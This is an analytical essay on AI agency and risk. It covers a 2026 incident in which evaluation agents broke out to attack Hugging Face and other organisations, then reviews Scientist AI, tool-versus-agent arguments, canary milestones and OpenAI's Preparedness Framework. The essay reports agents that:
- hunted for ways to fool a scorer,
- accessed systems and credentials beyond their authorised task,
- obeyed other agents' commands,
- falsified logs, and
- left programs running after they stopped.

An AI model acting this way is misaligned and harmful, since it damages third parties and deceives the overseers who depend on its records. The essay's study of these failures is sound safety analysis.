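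Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets. It did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day. By then, its agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

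Anthropic's models have behaved similarly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI reported in August that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

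### Why the agents did it

Early accounts assumed that the agents were trying to find answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions and may not have considered this cheating. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading parts of the agents' written reasoning about their next steps. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main motive for roughly 30.

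OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary motive, though it agrees that the agents reasoned a great deal about the scorer. The disagreement is limited, since most of the 100 agents gave both reasons. The figures are also rough. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and did not check the classification of motives closely. It is safer to conclude that the agents were trying to pass the test than to rely on the exact ranking of their reasons. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

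Many of the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, which weakens the suggestion that they saw nothing wrong. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But such objections rarely stopped an agent from continuing the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

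The agents did not need a hostile goal to do any of this, because credentials, internet access and control of other computers are useful for almost any purpose, including passing a test. Someone who checked the agents' assigned goals beforehand would have found no mention of Hugging Face.

### The incident on the four scales

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators rated the agents on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, but their reports allow a rough comparison between what the test required and what happened.

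| Property | What the test required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.4: working alone, in a closed environment | Close to A.5: acting outside that environment, with nobody supervising |
| Efficacy | E.1 or E.2: attacking a practice target | E.3 or E.4: controlling real companies' servers |
| Goal complexity | GC.3 or GC.4: finding a way to exploit one flaw | GC.4, with signs of GC.5: running joint projects and adopting new goals |
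| Generality | G.3: a broad model doing one kind of task | G.3: hacking, research, organising and persuasion |

Efficacy changed most, even though the models stayed the same. The scales also fit efficacy worst, because an agent that breaks into a server on the internet neither works through a human intermediary, as in a mediated environment, nor moves physical objects. The closest match is probably the physical row, because nobody could simply reset what the agents had done, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. A rating based on the closed environment would have put these agents near AlphaGo, so anyone rating an agent's efficacy should also ask what it could reach if it escaped that environment.

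The agents' goals changed too. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and sought access or information that might help the group. OpenAI quotes one agent as saying that its task had been an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Agents also took instructions from one another. One paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

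The four scales describe one agent at a time, so they don't measure what the group could do. To learn about the scorer, for example, an agent could leave behind a small program that reported to the message board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Only the other agents benefited from this. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A time horizon measured on single agents would have underestimated the group.

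### Agency, ability, isolation and numbers

The attack could not have happened in this form without agency. A model that only answered questions might have explained how to break into a server, but a person would have had to carry out the break-in. This is one reason some researchers propose building very capable models that are not agents.

But high agency doesn't determine how an agent will behave. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in this result, and "could" suggests a best case. If the figure is even roughly right, though, how a developer sets up a model can greatly change how dangerous it is.

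Persistence may explain more of what happened than any of the four properties does. The agents rarely gave up, even when they had concluded that a task was impossible. An agent could reach GC.4 by managing many difficult subgoals and still stop when it found that the task was broken. It would get the same rating on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale as an agent that broke into another company instead. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible or broken.

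Greater ability also mattered a great deal. AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well. OpenAI mentions a boat-racing program from about ten years ago that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. It had the same basic fault as the July agents, but it could only steer a simulated boat. The July agents found several previously unknown security flaws and combined them. A less capable model with the same persistence would probably have failed without getting out of the test environment.

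Better isolation would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, at least at the time. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI was not running that system on these evaluations, and problems are easier to detect in hindsight than as they happen. Isolation gets harder as agents become better at finding flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect tighter security alone to prevent similar incidents.

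The number of copies made an unlikely event likely. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one of 100 agents does so is about 1%. With 30,000 agents, it is about 95% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). Once one agent has started the board, the others only have to find it. Even if better safeguards cut the share of agents that would attack a third party 100-fold, from 10% in the test conditions to 0.1%, 30,000 agents would still include about 30 attackers.

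The AISI test suggests that a few capable agents, given enough access, can take unsanctioned actions without escaping. AISI ran the test only 122 times, and unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI also did not tell the agents explicitly what they must not do online.

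The causes multiplied one another's effects, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the blame. If the agents had been unable to act, or the environment had been secure, the other causes would not have led to a break-in at Hugging Face. Agency seems to have mattered most in turning a badly designed test into an attack. A broken question in an ordinary benchmark produces a wrong answer, but these agents had days to look for another way to pass.

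The three investigators' joint report covers only what they could establish, but Cotra, giving her own opinion in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and says that it may be the last one. The damage was limited, so her view depends on a forecast about more capable agents. The incident partly supports that forecast, because it shows that agents will sometimes cooperate without permission when they can. It doesn't show how much harm they would be willing to do, which the investigation didn't cover.

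### Does it matter whether a system is an agent?

One could reply that only a system's behaviour matters, whatever people call it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* comes close to this view. It argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not, so the remedies are familiar, such as isolating untrusted code and limiting what each credential can do. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it or how much agency that model had.

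This reply is right for a company under attack. It is less helpful to a developer who must decide, before a test, how strongly to isolate a model, because the behaviour that matters, such as a break-in, has not happened yet. The developer can still find out in advance how long the model will run unattended, what it could reach, and what it does when a task is impossible.

People may not understand early evidence from behaviour even when they have it. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the staff in charge of the response did not know how significant this was. They fixed the immediate security problem and allowed the evaluations to resume.

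Agents can also falsify the records of their behaviour. In at least 96 of the transcripts, they made the log show an output that the recorded command did not produce. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious experiment aimed at the automated scorer, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The same action can also be part of an attack or a defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters checked the content of the requests and could not detect that the sender was the victim. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

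So George was right that "agent-like" is a poor criterion when people use it as a single label. Its components are more useful, as long as someone outside the developer can assess them. The investigators could study transcripts from the model behind most of this attack but could not run their own tests on it, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it.

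## Scientist AI and related proposals: keeping capability, removing agency

If agency helped turn a faulty test into an attack on Hugging Face, developers might prevent such attacks by building capable systems without agency. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build such a system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI.

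Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency depends on intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent but has no affordances, while a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. They claim that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways people could lose control of an AI system. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances to answering questions, and have no goals.

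### How Scientist AI would work

Ordinary language models learn to write what people would write, including lies and flattery. The training data for Scientist AI would separate claims from facts. If a doctor wrote that a drug is safe, the data would record that the doctor wrote it, and the system would have to estimate the probability of the separate statement "the drug is safe."

The first component, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. It weights each theory by how well it fits and how short it is:

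P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−L).

P(T | D) is the probability of theory T given the data D, P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory were true, and L is the length of the theory in bits. The second component, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities, which it computes by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights.

Suppose two theories explain a chemical process equally well, but one takes 10 bits to state and the other takes 12. The shorter theory gets four times the weight, or 80% against 20%. If it implies a 1% risk of an explosion and the longer one implies 90%, the weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 90% = 18.8%. A system that relied only on the theory with the most weight would report 1%. Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that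 researchers have tried these methods only on small, specialised problems.

One intended use of Scientist AI is to help scientists by proposing hypotheses and experiments. Another is to check agents. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Meeting this condition would be expensive, because the checker's developer would have to keep up with the leading companies. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing leading model as the checker, which would give weaker assurances than training one from scratch.

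A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent with simple software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and reports what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this too, and say that preventing it requires laws and security as well as technical safeguards.

### A safety argument, but no finished system

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. A year later, its researchers set out a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, a condition they call consequence invariance.

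Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail, and customers react. A forecast of 5% might keep them calm and the risk at 5%, while a forecast of 90% might start a run on the bank and raise the risk to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate. If developers rewarded the system for accuracy after publication, it could learn to push events towards whatever was easiest to predict. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, and separate code would choose between the two forecasts by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one. Somebody would still have to choose the rule, but people could inspect it.

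The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with the safety check in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is defined by sorting the possible predictors, before training, into groups with similar error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of R = 10⁻¹² and C = 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C were 10¹², the upper limit would be 1, which is true of any probability.

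The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false assurances of safety that fit together, which would rarely happen by chance. They expect C to be modest because nothing in training rewards that pattern. Both claims are plausible, but neither is based on measurement. A sceptic could accept the proof and still think training a very good predictor tends to produce hidden planning, in which case C might be enormous.

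The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor. It gives requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but no working method. And someone has to define the harm that the safety check looks for. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand determined attempts to get round it would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

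LawZero's list of its research includes papers on the design and an experiment on existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but no trained Scientist AI. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is being trained, but the experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that would test the assumptions, and LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components.

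Critics think the system may arrive too late to matter, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026. Bengio seems to share some of this worry. He told CBS News after the Hugging Face attack that LawZero has moved to shorter-term goals that could have an effect earlier (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

### Many services instead of one agent

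Bengio's design removes the goals from a single, very general system. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had earlier questioned whether broad capability requires a single system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems translate, design and do research. When people need something new, they use a service that develops other services. The collection as a whole is general, and agents are just one kind of product it can supply.

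Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could be both safe and superhuman. A translator may need wide knowledge of the world, but its task is bounded because it ends when the text is finished. Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which consists of many tasks that specialised tools could automate. AI could therefore speed up its own development without an agent that rewrites itself, and people could guide the work without approving every step.

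Drexler warned that such services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents. According to the forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he later wrote that he took for granted that concerns about agents were important.

Events since 2019 support Drexler only in part. Specialised programs are still better at chess and some tasks in biology. He held that broad capabilities are best built by combining focused ones, but the most widely useful systems turned out to be single general models such as GPT-5, which companies adapt to many jobs. The July 2026 attack also makes it less reassuring to regard each request to GPT-5 as a bounded service, because each OpenAI agent had a bounded task too, and hundreds of them abandoned it for a joint project. Drexler had said that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further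 study.

### Regulating the combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that governments regulate AI according to how many of three properties it has: autonomy, generality and intelligence. His institute also supports LawZero (Infobae, *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, 2026), so his proposal and LawZero's are not entirely independent. The table summarises his tiers.

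| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | The developer registers with a national authority | Authorities approve a safety case and independent audits |
| All three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities approve a stricter safety case, which also covers control and an off switch |

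Aguirre would also prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP until governments agreed internationally to lift the limit.

AlphaFold 3 would probably count as strong only in intelligence, and OpenAI's July agents as strong in intelligence, generality and autonomy. A finished Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, so its developer would have to register it and make a safety case. These requirements seem reasonable, since people could misuse the system or turn it into an agent.

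The tiers don't deal well with autonomy added after release. If regulators judge a question-answering model in the form in which it was released, it counts as strong in two properties, but that classification may soon be wrong. If they judge it by what it could become with simple software added, most leading models already belong in the top tier, and few general models remain in the tier below. The scheme also relies heavily on the words "risk and use" to cover narrow tools, because a program like MegaSyn, which proposed nerve agents, is strong in one property at most.

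### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if developers could build a safe, capable system that only gives advice, people would soon replace it with an agent. The pressure comes from users, companies and armies that get better results from agents.

The first half of his argument is economic and concerns the time people take to approve actions. Suppose a job has 60 steps, and each step takes the system 2 seconds and a person 30 seconds to approve. The job takes 32 minutes. Doubling the system's speed saves one minute, but removing the person cuts the total to 2 minutes. As the system gets faster, human approval accounts for a larger share of the time.

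The human may not even improve the result. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with help from programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By around 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

In the second half of his argument, Gwern claims that agents also become more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. Similarly, medical statisticians who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop it after a fraction of the planned number of patients. Gwern adds that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can decline to act and so do anything a tool can. This assumes that the agent has learned when not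 to act.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a separate argument that doesn't depend on competition. If someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best plan, that plan should make good use of every available resource, including the tool itself. The tool may therefore recommend that its owner let it act.

Developers' choices in 2025 and 2026 largely fit the economic half. In January 2026, Infobae reported that Bengio acknowledged most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure for quick profits and lower costs. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that developers build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The July test also suggests why approval doesn't scale, since no staff could have approved every step taken by tens of thousands of agents.

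LawZero is also moving towards agents. It says its current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI, and Wiblin reports that Bengio now believes the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Bengio's April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), already presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents, so this isn't a complete reversal. Still, if the best-known advocate of non-agentic AI expects to supply agents too, a market of only tools seems unlikely.

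The economic argument against Scientist AI is weaker when the system is used as a checker. In the 60-step job, an automatic check that took one second per step would bring the time to 3 minutes. If the checker was good enough, a company would get much more protection for a small loss of speed.

Evidence for the second half is mixed. DeepSeek's model became much better at mathematics by learning from its own attempts, but it only wrote answers for a program to check, which requires far less freedom than acting on the internet. Gwern's list of useful "actions" includes attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a network gives each part of its input, but GPT-2 used attention and was not an agent. Running experiments in the world has different safety implications. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could design good experiments without being an agent, but people would then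 have to carry them out, which brings back the delay.

### Are agents with readable steps safer?

If agents are coming anyway, it matters how developers build them. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human comparisons, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that agents made from language models were an unusually safe route to powerful AI. He meant programs such as AutoGPT, which break a goal into human-readable steps and pass each one to a language model.

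Christiano thought this helped in several ways. The model would choose steps that people would approve of, given the goal, and avoid plans they would find unacceptable. Developers could reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive people. People could also see what the whole system was doing and would have more places to intervene. He also worried that neglecting such agents would lead to a sudden jump in ability later, when investment arrived. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI by a day, later progress would slow by about half a day.

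His argument was about agents with separate, readable parts. He expected the benefits to shrink if developers instead optimised a system from end to end, rewarding only the final result. Developers have since relied heavily on such rewards. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how they reward models for whole series of actions that solve a problem, and reports that the best score on a set of real programming tasks rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. The resulting agents still write out steps in English, but training no longer favours steps merely because a person would approve of them.

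Christiano also wrote that language-model agents could perhaps become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task. This now looks too optimistic. CBS News quotes Bengio as saying that current training leads "almost systematically" to reward hacking, and the July agents spent days trying to fool a scorer. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway, so readable steps did not keep them to plans people would accept.

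The readable steps helped afterwards, because investigators could study the agents' motives in their written reasoning. But such steps protect people only if someone, or some trustworthy program, reads them in time. An honest predictor would be well suited to that job, so Christiano's approach and Bengio's could work together.

### Should agency count alone?

For the risk of losing control of a system, agency, in the sense of goal-directedness, should count together with intelligence and affordances. Multiplying scores for the three captures this better than adding them. As an invented example, suppose that on scales from 0 to 1 for goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence, a superb Go program gets 0.9, 0.05 and 0.9, and a mediocre office agent with internet access gets 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The Go program has the higher sum, 1.85 against 1.7, but the office agent correctly ranks first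 when the scores are multiplied, with about 0.18 against 0.04. A system that almost entirely lacks one of the three properties gets a low product, as the argument from three pillars requires.

Multiplication would also give MegaSyn a score near zero, which understates its risk of misuse. A person who uses a tool to design a weapon supplies the goal and carries out the plan, so the tool doesn't need agency. Evaluators therefore have to assess misuse separately, even when a system lacks agency.

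Evaluators should score a general model's goal-directedness and affordances as they would be after someone had added tools, memory and a planning loop. The developer's intentions are weak evidence of what others will add, particularly for an open-weight model. A restriction such as Scientist AI's should lower the score only to the extent that users can't remove it.

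## Canary milestones and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: choosing by consequence

Recency, breadth of competence, generality and agency describe a system, and evaluators then have to work out what the system might lead to. They can also start with an outcome that would matter and ask which abilities would bring it about. Forecasters have tried this by mapping the steps towards major advances in AI. OpenAI does it by naming catastrophes its models might make possible and testing for the abilities involved.

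Early attempts at such forecasting were lists of warning signs, known as canaries after the birds that coal miners used to detect poisonous air. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises a list by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni that included fully self-driving cars, conversation systems that can answer complex questions, and programs that formulate their own learning problems. Chatbots can now answer complex questions, and Waymo's cars drive themselves in some places. But the list doesn't connect its signs to later advances, so a forecaster who saw ChatGPT in 2022 could not have used it to predict what would come next.

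*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a chapter first published as an article in 2021, proposes a map of which advances depend on which others.

### How to find a canary

The method starts with an event to watch for, such as the automation of a certain kind of job. Researchers ask experts what stands in the way. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods she uses, and a psychologist can describe human abilities that machines lack, but neither is an expert on the route to human-level AI. Overcoming each limitation they identify becomes a milestone.

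Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A would allow further progress on B. A group can agree on a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A. The experts can draw separate maps and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they pick out the milestones on which many others depend. A milestone qualifies as a canary if many arrows leave it, or if it is a bottleneck, meaning the only way to reach something important. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar, because missing an important milestone could be far worse than wasting some effort on one that turns out not to matter.

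The table describes a graph of five milestones. The arrows come from Cremer and Whittlestone's hypotheses. Variable binding is the ability to represent things separately from their roles, so that "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same concepts in different roles. Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it.

| Milestone | Arrows lead to | Milestones that depend on it, directly or indirectly |
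|---|---|---|
| Variable binding | Flexible memory, mathematical reasoning | 4 |
| Flexible memory | Continual learning, revising old interpretations | 2 |
| Mathematical reasoning | None | 0 |
| Continual learning | None | 0 |
| Revising old interpretations | None | 0 |

Variable binding and flexible memory each have two outgoing arrows, but variable binding is the stronger canary because all four other milestones depend on it. Flexible memory also qualifies because it is a bottleneck, the only milestone that leads directly to continual learning. If an expert added an arrow from mathematical reasoning to continual learning, continual learning could be reached without flexible memory.

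An earlier canary gives more warning, but the warning is less reliable. If each arrow independently has a 70% chance of being right, the link from flexible memory to continual learning has a 70% chance of holding, but the link from variable binding, which is two arrows away, has only a 49% chance.

### The map for high-level machine intelligence

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the key cognitive measures needed for economically relevant tasks. They took their milestones from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts, in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, about the main limitations of machine learning. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows without the experts and describe the resulting map as far from definitive.

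They picked out variable binding, flexible memory and "positing unobservables" as canaries. They expected variable binding to support grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory would in turn allow systems to learn from changing data, keep learning over time and revise old interpretations when new information arrived. Positing unobservables is the ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or a person's intentions. On the map, it depends on handling abstract concepts and leads to reasoning about causes.

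Some of the predicted advances have arrived. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing in the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) also mentions an OpenAI model's gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Flexible memory did not arrive with these advances, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Software that keeps notes and summaries has since helped GPT-6 Astra greatly in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it is doubtful whether this counts as continual learning.

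It is harder to tell whether the canaries themselves arrived. Karvonen's chess network tracked which piece stood on which square, which is arguably a simple form of variable binding, but it did so only for chess. The evidence on unobservables is also mixed. A similar chess network internally estimated the players' skill, which the board doesn't show, yet in early 2026 leading models still struggled to count the objects in a picture.

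Without an agreed test for variable binding, nobody could have reported that AI had achieved it and warned that progress in mathematics would follow. People can only infer it from the advances it was supposed to predict, which is too late. The map was a reasonable account of what AI lacked in 2021, but it would not have given early warning.

An observable milestone would work better. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 described much the same route to automated AI research, starting with models that are very good at programming. Four also mentioned task length as a sign to watch, and expected systems to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than 40 hours. Evaluators can measure this in principle, but METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so evaluators would need longer tasks to tell whether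 a model had reached 40.

### When the map misleads

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to take part in their study and 25 accepted, ten of whom they had found through recommendations and professional connections. Even in this small sample, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so they would probably draw different arrows on a map. Because the map depends on who draws it, Cremer and Whittlestone recommend large and varied groups, though they admit that a small group of similar people is easier to run.

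Progress can also bypass the mapped steps. In another example, Cremer and Whittlestone imagine asking the managers of online political campaigns what limits their ability to manipulate voters. The managers might reply that people stop talking to automated accounts once they realize the accounts are automated. Language experts would then map the steps to a more convincing program and might choose sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes in text, as a canary. But large language models learned sentiment analysis and fluent conversation together, by predicting text, so someone who monitored papers on sentiment analysis would have had little warning of ChatGPT. The example was hypothetical, and Cremer and Whittlestone expected groups to revise their maps, but revising a map after an unexpected advance gives no warning of that advance.

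Outsiders may not notice when a company reaches a milestone. Of the 20 people in Field and colleagues' study who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Sarma and colleagues consider how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They think the companies are best placed to track it but may be reluctant to share what they find.

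Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a good map of what AI lacks could serve as a research agenda and speed up the event it was meant to warn about, but they say this risk has to be weighed against the benefit of being able to debate and shape AI's effects in advance. They also concede that predicting which advances depend on which is very hard. But researchers already rely on their own assumptions about this when they choose a project, and Cremer and Whittlestone argue that a group can bring those assumptions into the open. This is a fair defence of trying the method, though only trials can show whether group maps are more accurate than individual guesses.

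### Five tests for a dangerous ability

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model is dangerous now. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, sets out how the company decides which abilities to track. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

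The risk that a model helps a beginner make a known biological weapon is plausible if someone can describe a causal path from the model's help to the harm, such as a beginner following its instructions and releasing a pathogen. It is measurable if evaluators can test abilities that closely track the danger, for example by asking the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. It is severe if the attack could kill or gravely injure thousands.

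A harm is "net new" if the same kind of actor could not have caused it, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. Harm from a weapon therefore counts if a beginner made the weapon, but not if the maker was an expert who could already make it. The last test is met if people feel the harm immediately or if nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it has begun. An epidemic could meet the second condition even if it spread slowly.

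These tests can exclude a dangerous tool. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that proposed nerve agents, used open data and ran on a 2015 computer. Experts could therefore get its designs without frontier AI, so the risk would probably fail the "net new" test. A search that starts from consequences can still miss such a tool if it covers only what the newest models add.

OpenAI applied the tests to its own earlier list and stopped tracking persuasion because the risks did not fit its criteria. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The decision shows how much the choice of consequence affects which developments get tracked, since Cremer and Whittlestone used voter manipulation as one of their two examples. A distorted election may do great damage without killing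 thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI also lists "research categories", abilities that do not pass all five tests but could still contribute to severe harm. They include long-range autonomy and a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, deliberately underperform on evaluations, or undermine safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the list too, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them without classified information.

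### High and Critical

Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of severe harm through a new kind of route.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
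| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
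| Self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by sustained progress at five times the 2024 speed |

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified what protections the Critical standard requires. Its speed test for self-improvement measures the calendar time needed to develop a new generation of models. If one generation took 20 weeks in 2024, an equivalent improvement would have to take four weeks, and that pace would have to last several months.

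To classify a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset warning scores. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, using the best available supporting software. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can order slower, more thorough studies, such as laboratory trials.

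Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drew similar lines in 2025. Its lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons, which is close to OpenAI's High level. Its upper threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts. Unlike OpenAI's Critical level, which depends on what becomes possible, this upper threshold depended mainly on who would benefit. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the protections for the lower threshold to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

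### How Astra became Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

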